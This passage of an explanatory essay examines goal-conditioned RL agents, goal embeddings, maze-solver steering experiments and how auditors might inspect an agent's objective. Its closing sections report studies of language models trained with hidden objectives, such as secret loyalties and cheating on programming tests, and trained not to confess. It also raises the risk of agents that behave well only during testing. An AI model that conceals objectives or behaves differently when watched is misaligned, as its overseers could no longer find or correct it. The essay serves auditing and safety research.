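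The Stockfish objection is also weaker here, because hindsight relabelling lets the critic learn estimates for many goals at once, while Stockfish's rules were meant only for winning.

The proposal is meant to remove an objective that training put inside a system, and changing the goal input doesn't necessarily do that. If an agent learned to go to red doors whatever goal picture it was given, it would ignore a new picture and still go to red doors. Someone who found the real goal in its network could overwrite that instead.

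The comments on the post include a human example. Over a couple of years, one person's job included building a prototype of an office, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The author took this as evidence that people contain a retargetable search, and thought that someone able to edit a brain could lock that search onto a single target. But this person's colleagues redirected him by asking, and his own reasons for doing what they asked stayed the same from task to task.

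Commanding a new goal changes what the agent does now, but it doesn't remove any other tendencies the agent may have. This matters a lot for a trained actor but hardly at all for LeWM, because programmers wrote LeWM's search and gave it no other objective. For a trained actor, success with new commands is only weak evidence that the proposal would work on a system whose goal nobody supplied.

### A maze-solver without a goal input

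In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect such a system. Their network takes an image of a maze as input and controls a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

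About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Not all of the other 60% were failures, since the mouse may need to make the same turn to reach cheese in a new place.

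The researchers then set one number in one channel to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese. According to an earlier write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, this worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. They calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to each target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move probabilities, not rates of reaching the target. On a ten-step path, 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly and 0.695 gives 2.6%, although a mouse that strays can still arrive later.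 Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector combined their effects. Turner, who worked on both studies, calls the resulting control "limited but substantial".

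These edits probably did not change the mouse's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it would do nothing if the network already detected the cheese perfectly. The 11 channels look more like a map of where the cheese is. On that reading, the mouse went to the edited spot because the network detected cheese there, and its tendency to seek cheese stayed the same. Replacing a goal embedding, by contrast, does not give the agent false information about the maze.

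Later parts of the network also limit what such an edit can do. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate which way to go. They point to the cheese when it is in the top-right area, but often still point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. So even if later layers receive correct information about a new target, they can still direct the agent toward the old one.

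Mini and colleagues gained some control without understanding most of the network, which partly answers the worry about incomplete interpretability. But partial control may not be enough to remove a dangerous objective, because undiscovered parts of the network can still direct behaviour towards it.

### Adding two goal embeddings

If goals are vectors, one might hope to combine two goals by adding them. What this does depends on the score. With the optimal contrastive score, adding the embeddings of g and h gives

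φ(s,a)·[ψ(g) + ψ(h)] = log[p(g|s,a) · p(h|s,a)] − log[p(g) · p(h)]

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the highest product of the two occupancies. Suppose it has three options:

| Action | Occupancy of g | Occupancy of h | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.41 |

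The agent goes to the middle, which keeps both goals within reach. The product is the probability that one run is at g and a separate run is at h, each at its own random time, not the probability that a single run visits both. If the middle route ends at two one-way doors, one to g and one to h, the middle still has the highest product even though no run can visit both goals.

Given the average of the two goal embeddings, a latent planner that minimises squared distance will minimise the average of its squared distances to both. That average is lowest halfway between the two embeddings, so the planner may stop there without reaching either goal.

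### Adding two rewards

Forward-backward representations are another way to build an agent with a goal vector, and here adding vectors does add rewards. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them, the method trains two networks. The backward network gives each state an embedding B(s), and the forward network gives each state and action an embedding F(s,a,z), where z is the vector for the current task. Training makes their dot product match the expected number of future visits to a state, with later visits counting for less, divided by how common that state is in the data:

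F(s,a,z)·B(g) = visits(g | s,a) / ρ(g)

This is the contrastive ratio without the logarithm, up to a constant factor. To specify a task, someone chooses a reward r(s) for each state and averages B(s)·r(s) over the data to get z. The value of an action is then F(s,a,z)·z. Because z is an average of rewards times embeddings, the vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors.

Adding two goal embeddings without weighting them gives the rarer goal a larger reward. Using B(g) as the task vector is equivalent to setting a reward of 1/ρ(g) at g, where ρ(g) is the frequency of g in the data. If g makes up 10% of the data and h makes up 1%, B(g) + B(h) rewards each visit to h ten times as much as a visit to g. Multiplying each embedding by its state's frequency makes the rewards equal.

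The forward network also receives z, so the agent doesn't simply blend its behaviour for g with its behaviour for h. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a theorem that the agent acts optimally for any bounded reward if the networks fit exactly and the policy for every z is optimal for that z. Real networks don't fit exactly, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on recordings can cause errors for actions the recordings don't cover.

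Even a perfect agent of this kind may visit only one of the two goals. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every step at g or h, the goals are 20 steps apart, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Once it is at g, staying is worth 100, while moving to h and staying there is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100 ≈ 82, so it stays at g. The sum of the rewards therefore means something closer to "g or h" than "g and h".

### The rat and three cheeses

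Abel and Ho illustrate the general problem with a rat that has two goals. One is to get a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to get the same big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal detours to the small cheese. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning would give a route that collects all three.

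Adding two goal embeddings doesn't reliably produce a route that combines both goals. Suppose the state records which cheeses the rat has eaten. The target state for A is then "yellow and blue eaten, pink left", and the target for B is "yellow and pink eaten, blue left". The state in which all three are eaten matches neither target, so it earns nothing under the sum of the two rewards. A forward-backward agent would do best to reach one target and leave the last cheese alone. The contrastive product has the same problem, because it also counts only time in those two states. A rat that has reached one can never reach the other, since it can't put back a cheese it has eaten.

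In this case, someone could set the agent's goal to the state in which all the cheeses are gone. That state would have a single goal embedding, but the embedding wouldn't be the sum of the other two. Abel and Ho also describe work on a formal system in which goals can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". The system requires some assumptions about the rewards, and its operations involve more than adding vectors.

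### Goals the agent never trained on

An encoder will produce an embedding for almost any input, but the agent may not be able to use that embedding well, as with the fourth room in Schaul and colleagues' maze. Recent results depend heavily on the training method.

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) trained agents on recordings from mazes and then tested them in new layouts, with some planning added at test time. In a medium-sized maze with a point-shaped robot, contrastive agents succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a quasimetric method and 89.1% for an agent that learned Q-values by temporal differences. This test doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar goals because the walls were new as well, and an agent with a correct goal embedding could still fail if the routes it had learned were out of date.

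Other work tries to widen the range of goals that agents train on. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) generated outcomes that no single recorded run contained, using a model of where an agent could end up. Training behavioural clones with these imagined outcomes as goals significantly improved the clones' performance on tasks that require joining parts of different runs. Nakamura and colleagues gave a contrastive agent extra training on states from late in its runs, which would otherwise rarely be used as goals. On a real robotic hand that turns a valve to a chosen angle, this raised success to about 60%, roughly 1.5 times the rate of the standard method.

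*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) instead learns how observations, goals and actions relate so that a robot can extrapolate beyond its demonstrations. It substantially improved success with unfamiliar goals on five simulated tasks and two real ones. But it requires a compact description of the goal and has not yet been extended to goals given as images or in words.

### Goals that no single state captures

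Many goals, like getting a puck close to a point, allow a range of outcomes. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) trains agents on sets of states for this reason. A forward-backward agent can handle a set by rewarding every state in it. A contrastive agent would need the total occupancy of the set:

p(set|s,a) = Σ p(gᵢ) · exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(gᵢ))

For the set {g, h}, this gives the "sum" column of the earlier table. The agent could calculate these values from separate scores, but in general no single embedding would give the same ranking of actions, so replacing ψ(g) isn't enough.

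Some goals can't be written as rewards for individual states and actions. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that every standard finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no such reward can separate from the rest. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but mustn't mix them. If each turn earns a separate reward, left-left and right-right together earn the same total as left-right and right-left together, so the two acceptable routes can't both score higher than the two forbidden ones. The agent would need to remember its first turn, or someone would have to add that turn to the state.

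Subtracting embeddings can also fail to express a prohibition such as "reach g but avoid h". With the contrastive score, an agent given ψ(g) − ψ(h) maximises the ratio of g's occupancy to h's. An action with an occupancy of 0.50 for g and 0.01 for h has a ratio of 50. An action with 0.001 for g and 0.00001 for h has a ratio of 100, so the agent chooses it, although it will hardly ever reach g.

A forward-backward agent can instead treat h as a penalty, which is encoded in the vector and weighed against the agent's other rewards. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at g, and γ is 0.99, it might have a choice between a shortcut that reaches g in 10 steps but passes through h on the fifth, and a detour that takes 50 steps and avoids h. The agent will take the shortcut unless the penalty for h is more than about 31. A penalty above 100 would rule out such shortcuts however long the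 detour, because the discounted reward from being at g can never exceed 100. But if an action only risks entering h, the penalty counts in proportion to the risk, so a small enough risk can still be worth taking.

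## What can an auditor learn from the embeddings?

An auditor can use a goal-conditioned agent's embeddings to find out which goal someone gave the agent and which actions its critic scores highest for that goal. But the auditor has to test the agent to learn whether it will take those actions and what it will do in situations unlike its training.

An auditor mainly wants to know what the agent will pursue, especially in situations where nobody has observed it. A goal input shows only what someone told the agent to pursue. For example, the agent given a picture of a door ignores it and goes to whatever is red. An auditor who relied on its goal input would wrongly conclude that it pursues the door.

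### Auditing a contrastive agent

Suppose a contrastive agent with a separate actor is commanded to reach goal g in the four-room maze. The auditor can start by encoding every state s and mapping its ψ-similarity to the goal, ψ(s)·ψ(g). If the theorem of Bastankhah and colleagues applies, these similarities act as the agent's reward, so the map shows which states should attract the agent. A second map, of the highest similarity score available in each state, estimates the agent's prospects of reaching g from there.

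The next step is to look for high ψ-similarity away from the goal. Some of these high values are harmless, such as those along the trail to a goal the agent has already found. An isolated peak, where ψ-similarity is higher than everywhere around it, is more suspicious. You et al. used a map of this kind to find the latent planner's traps in the two-room task.

Complete maps are only possible in small environments. In one of the maze tasks that Eysenbach and colleagues used, 111 numbers describe the state of a walking robot. Trying just two values for each number would mean checking about 2.6 × 10³³ states. An auditor could map the robot's position while keeping its joints in one posture, but would miss any peak that depends on posture.

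The auditor can then edit the embeddings and see how the agent responds. Bastankhah and colleagues did this during training, when they gave a patch of the maze the goal's embedding. The same edit has no effect on an agent whose networks are frozen, because such an agent uses at most φ(s,a)·ψ(g) to choose an action for g, and that product doesn't include the patch's own ψ. An auditor would have to keep training a copy of the agent, and the copy's response may differ from what the original would do today. To test the original, the auditor can change ψ(g) or φ(s,a), provided that the agent uses them.

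Finally, the auditor needs to check whether the actor follows the critic. The auditor could draw 1,000 random actions in each of many states, score them all, and see where the actor's own choice ranks. If the actor maximises the score, its choices should rank near the top, whereas random choices would rank in the middle on average. Even a perfect actor may not always pick the highest-scoring action, because designers often also reward it for some randomness. At the fork, where left scores 0.2 and right scores 0.8, the agent should go right about 65% of the time at a temperature of 1. If it went right in 95 runs out of 100, the critic's scores would not fully explain its behaviour.

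This last check matters most, because only the actor chooses actions after training. Training made the actor agree with the critic in familiar states, so the test should include new states and goals, where the two networks may generalise differently. Even if they agree there, the critic may be wrong, as it was at the junction, where the agent followed it and took the worse route.

### Different vectors, same agent

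Reading the map of ψ-similarity takes for granted that the angles between goal vectors mean something. Training may not determine them. As with the vectors of Schaul and colleagues, replacing every φ by Aφ and every ψ by A⁻ᵀψ, where A is an invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ its inverse transpose, leaves all the scores the same. If the training loss depends only on the scores, it can't favour one version over the other. But the ψ-similarity becomes

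(A⁻ᵀψ(s))·(A⁻ᵀψ(g)) = ψ(s)ᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹ψ(g)

This equals the old ψ-similarity for all vectors only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which makes A a rotation or a reflection.

In the fork example, the action embeddings were (0.2, 0.9) for left and (0.8, 0.3) for right, and ψ(g) was (1, 0). Adding the second entry of each action embedding to its first gives (1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.3). Subtracting the first entry of each goal or state embedding from its second compensates for this change. ψ(g) becomes (1, −1), and its inner products with the action embeddings are still 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right.

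| Place | Original ψ | Similarity to g | New ψ | New similarity to g | Right's score minus left's, in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal g | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Cellar | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, −1.4) | 2.0 | 0.84 |

In the original version, the kitchen and the cellar are equally similar to the goal. In the new one, the cellar is as similar to the goal as the goal is to itself. Swapping the additions and subtractions would make the kitchen that similar instead. An auditor looking for goal-like places would therefore suspect different rooms depending on the version, even though the agent's scores and choices are the same in all of them.

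This freedom is large in a real agent. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) calculates its size for word vectors, which training also determines only through their products with a second set of vectors. By its formula, vectors with 64 entries allow 4,096 independent ways to vary A, and 2,079 of them change the angles. Film recommenders have the same problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosine similarity of learned embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them, can be arbitrary even when training fixes their dot products.

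Changing A doesn't change the scores, so the order of the actions and the gaps between their scores also stay the same. If one goal's embedding is the sum of two others, it remains their sum. The embeddings' individual entries, lengths, angles and ψ-similarities generally do change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends analysing quantities that such changes don't affect. The table's last column gives an example of these quantities. Going right raises the score for g and for the cellar but lowers it for the kitchen, so at this fork the critic's scores place the cellar in the same direction as the goal.

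Carrington and colleagues also suggest putting the vectors into a standard form, spread equally in all directions. This removes most of the freedom, leaving only rotations and reflections, and an auditor could use it to compare two agents. But Carrington and colleagues point out that a mathematically natural choice needn't be the best for any particular task, so the standard form doesn't make the angles a better guide to behaviour.

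### When the angles do mean something

Bastankhah and colleagues could use ψ-similarity to predict where their agents went, which seems to conflict with the cellar example. One difference is that their embeddings have length 1 throughout training, so their agents could never have learned the new goal vector in the table, (1, −1), which has length 1.41.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that requiring length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch the axes. Its proof fails in some special cases. For example, if all the vectors are (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), stretching one axis and shrinking the other by the right amounts keeps every length at 1 but changes the angle. With enough vectors in varied directions, though, only rotations and reflections keep all the lengths at 1, and these preserve angles. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't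 help, as the paper also explains. In the kitchen and cellar example, the new vectors would give cosines of 0.45 for the kitchen and 0.93 for the cellar, whereas the original ones gave 0.6 for both.

The theorem about ψ-similarity also assumes that φ(s,a) is the average embedding of the states that follow, E[ψ(s_f)]. Multiplying φ by A and ψ by A⁻ᵀ generally breaks this link unless A is a rotation or reflection, because the new action embedding is A·E[ψ(s_f)] while the average of the new state embeddings is A⁻ᵀ·E[ψ(s_f)]. Before trusting a map of ψ-similarity, an auditor should find out whether training fixed the lengths of the embeddings. It is also worth checking in recorded runs whether φ(s,a) points roughly the same way as the average embedding of the later states.

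This problem is more limited in agents that use distances. A latent planner compares a predicted embedding directly with the goal's, so stretching its embeddings unevenly would change the distances between them and could change its plans. A map of these embedding distances shows what the planner's search minimises, even where they poorly match the real distance to the goal.

### Comparing scores for different goals

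Scores don't depend on A, but some training methods still don't fully determine them. Bastankhah and colleagues trained their critic to pick the state-action pair that led to a given future, so its scores for any one goal can all be off by the same arbitrary amount.

At the fork, the goal with embedding (0, 1) had scores of 0.9 for left and 0.3 for right. Adding 5 to both gives 5.9 and 5.3. The agent still goes left for that goal, but an auditor who compared 5.9 with the 0.8 for g might think that the agent preferred the other goal or could reach it more easily. (Embeddings of length 1 rule out an offset of 5, but a gap between two goals' scores can still be misleading.)

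The yes-or-no version of contrastive training doesn't have this flaw. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its objective has a single peak for each combination of state, action and goal, so there is only one optimal score. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) deals with the more harmful kind of offset, which belongs to the state and action, by subtracting a correction from each score:

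log of the average of exp(f) over randomly drawn goals

In the earlier example, action a had a true score of 0.69, but an offset lowered it to −1.39, below action b's −0.69. The goal made up 10% of the data and had an occupancy of 0.20 after a. For a, exp(f) is 0.25 at the goal and averages 0.111 over the other states. Its average over all the data is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.125, whose logarithm is −2.08. Subtracting −2.08 from −1.39 restores 0.69. The correction for b is zero, so a again scores higher than b.

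A similar correction works when the offset depends only on the goal. For each goal, the auditor averages exp(f) over the state-action pairs in the data and subtracts the logarithm of that average from f. With an optimal critic, this recovers log[p(g|s,a)/p(g)]. Multiplying the ratio inside the logarithm by the goal's frequency, p(g), gives the goal's occupancy, p(g|s,a). The auditor can then judge from the agent's past behaviour which of two goals it is more likely to reach after an action, but this doesn't show which goal it favours.

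### A language model in a maze

Many agents have no goal encoder to inspect. A language-model agent, for example, usually receives its goal as part of a text prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the goal inside one of these agents. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, mazes written in symbols and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They ran the agent ten times in each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

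The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the agent seems to have responded to the task rather than followed a habit such as heading for one corner.

To see what the model encoded about the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict what was in a given square from the model's internal activity and the square's coordinates. Its predictions were right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% in 11 by 11 mazes, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. It correctly labelled the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on maze size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes.

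The auditor of a goal-conditioned agent could read the goal's position from the input, as could Arghal and colleagues, because the letter G marked it in the prompt. Their method adds evidence about whether the model still encodes this information when it has to act, and about where it might represent the maze incorrectly.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded mazes to test whether the agent's bad moves were reasonable given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but often two of the four possible moves are good, so a bad move has a fair chance of being right in a different maze. Also, of the moves that looked wrong in the decoded maze, between 61% and 87% were right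 in the real one, depending on the maze's size. The small network must therefore often have incorrectly decoded information that the agent had represented correctly.

Another decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. It rarely got longer plans completely right. Its best rate for five moves in a row was 7.3%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to be much use for predicting where the agent will end up.

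Changing the model's moves by editing its activity was harder than reading the activity. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers did. Replacing that much activity, however, is close to giving the model the other prompt. In an agent that uses ψ(g), an auditor can change the goal alone by replacing one vector.

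The most revealing result about the agent's goals came from watching its behavior. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some mazes that had no door. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. But the prompt also explained at length how keys open doors, so the agent may partly have been misapplying its instructions. Either way, an auditor who read the prompt, or decoded the goal's position perfectly, would not have learned that a key could draw the agent off its route.

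### Looking for hidden objectives

Some researchers deliberately train an unwanted objective into a language model and see whether auditors can find it. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, a model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. But a team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

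Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language-model agent that can repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of praising work only when a particular company's researchers ask. Some learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The auditing agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

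With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool made the model continue pieces of plain text, with another model supplying varied openings, and raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by an average of almost four percentage points.

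One internal tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many features that people can often interpret. In a model that was biased against AI regulation, the features were related to AI governance. The auditing agent then asked about that topic and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features were related to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. It seems easier to read a topic from a network than to work out what the network does about it. Similarly, it is probably easier to read a goal from ψ(g) than to work out what the network does about that goal.

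These figures may overstate performance in harder cases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may have left clearer traces than an objective that emerged gradually would. Also, some of the behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than objectives.

Another approach is to make models more likely to disclose their objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors they had just made. When questioned later about sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to reveal their hidden objectives, even under pressure from the prompt to conceal them. This might be harder with models trained not to confess, like those in AuditBench.

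The hidden objectives in these studies came from training, not through a goal input, where an auditor could have read them in seconds. Adding a goal input to the same models would let an auditor read each new command but would leave the trained-in behaviour in place. Questioning a model and inspecting its activity can sometimes uncover such a behaviour, but neither method can rule out others that appear only in conditions the auditor never tried.

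### Does a goal input make an objective auditable?

A separate goal input makes some things much easier to check. It gives the auditor an exact record of every command and allows experiments in which only the goal changes. Bastankhah and colleagues also suggest that people could guide such agents by designing their embeddings rather than their rewards.

The objection is that the embeddings can give false assurance. An auditor might find a sensible goal vector and accurate scores, and approve an agent whose actor has learned to do something else. If the agent had no goal input, the auditor would at least know that its objective was still unknown. A capable agent might also behave well only during testing, which Arghal and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. This seems unlikely for an agent that steers a dot around a maze, but less so for a language model.

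The strength of the objection depends on what chooses the actions. A latent planner like LeWM minimises only the distance to the goal embedding, so an auditor can be confident about the criterion and concentrate on the behaviour it produces. A critic that scores a short list of actions is nearly as easy to inspect. When a separate actor chooses the actions, the goal input and the critic give the auditor only a hypothesis about behaviour. The objection is strongest in this case, and an audit that examined only the embeddings would deserve little trust.

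Testing can make up for part of this. Suppose an auditor draws 300 combinations of goal and starting point at random, and the agent heads for the commanded goal every time. An agent that went somewhere else in 1% of such cases would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time, so this agent's failure rate is probably below 1%. But this conclusion holds only for situations drawn in the same way. If none of the 300 mazes had a key in it, the auditor wouldn't know what the agent does when it sees one.
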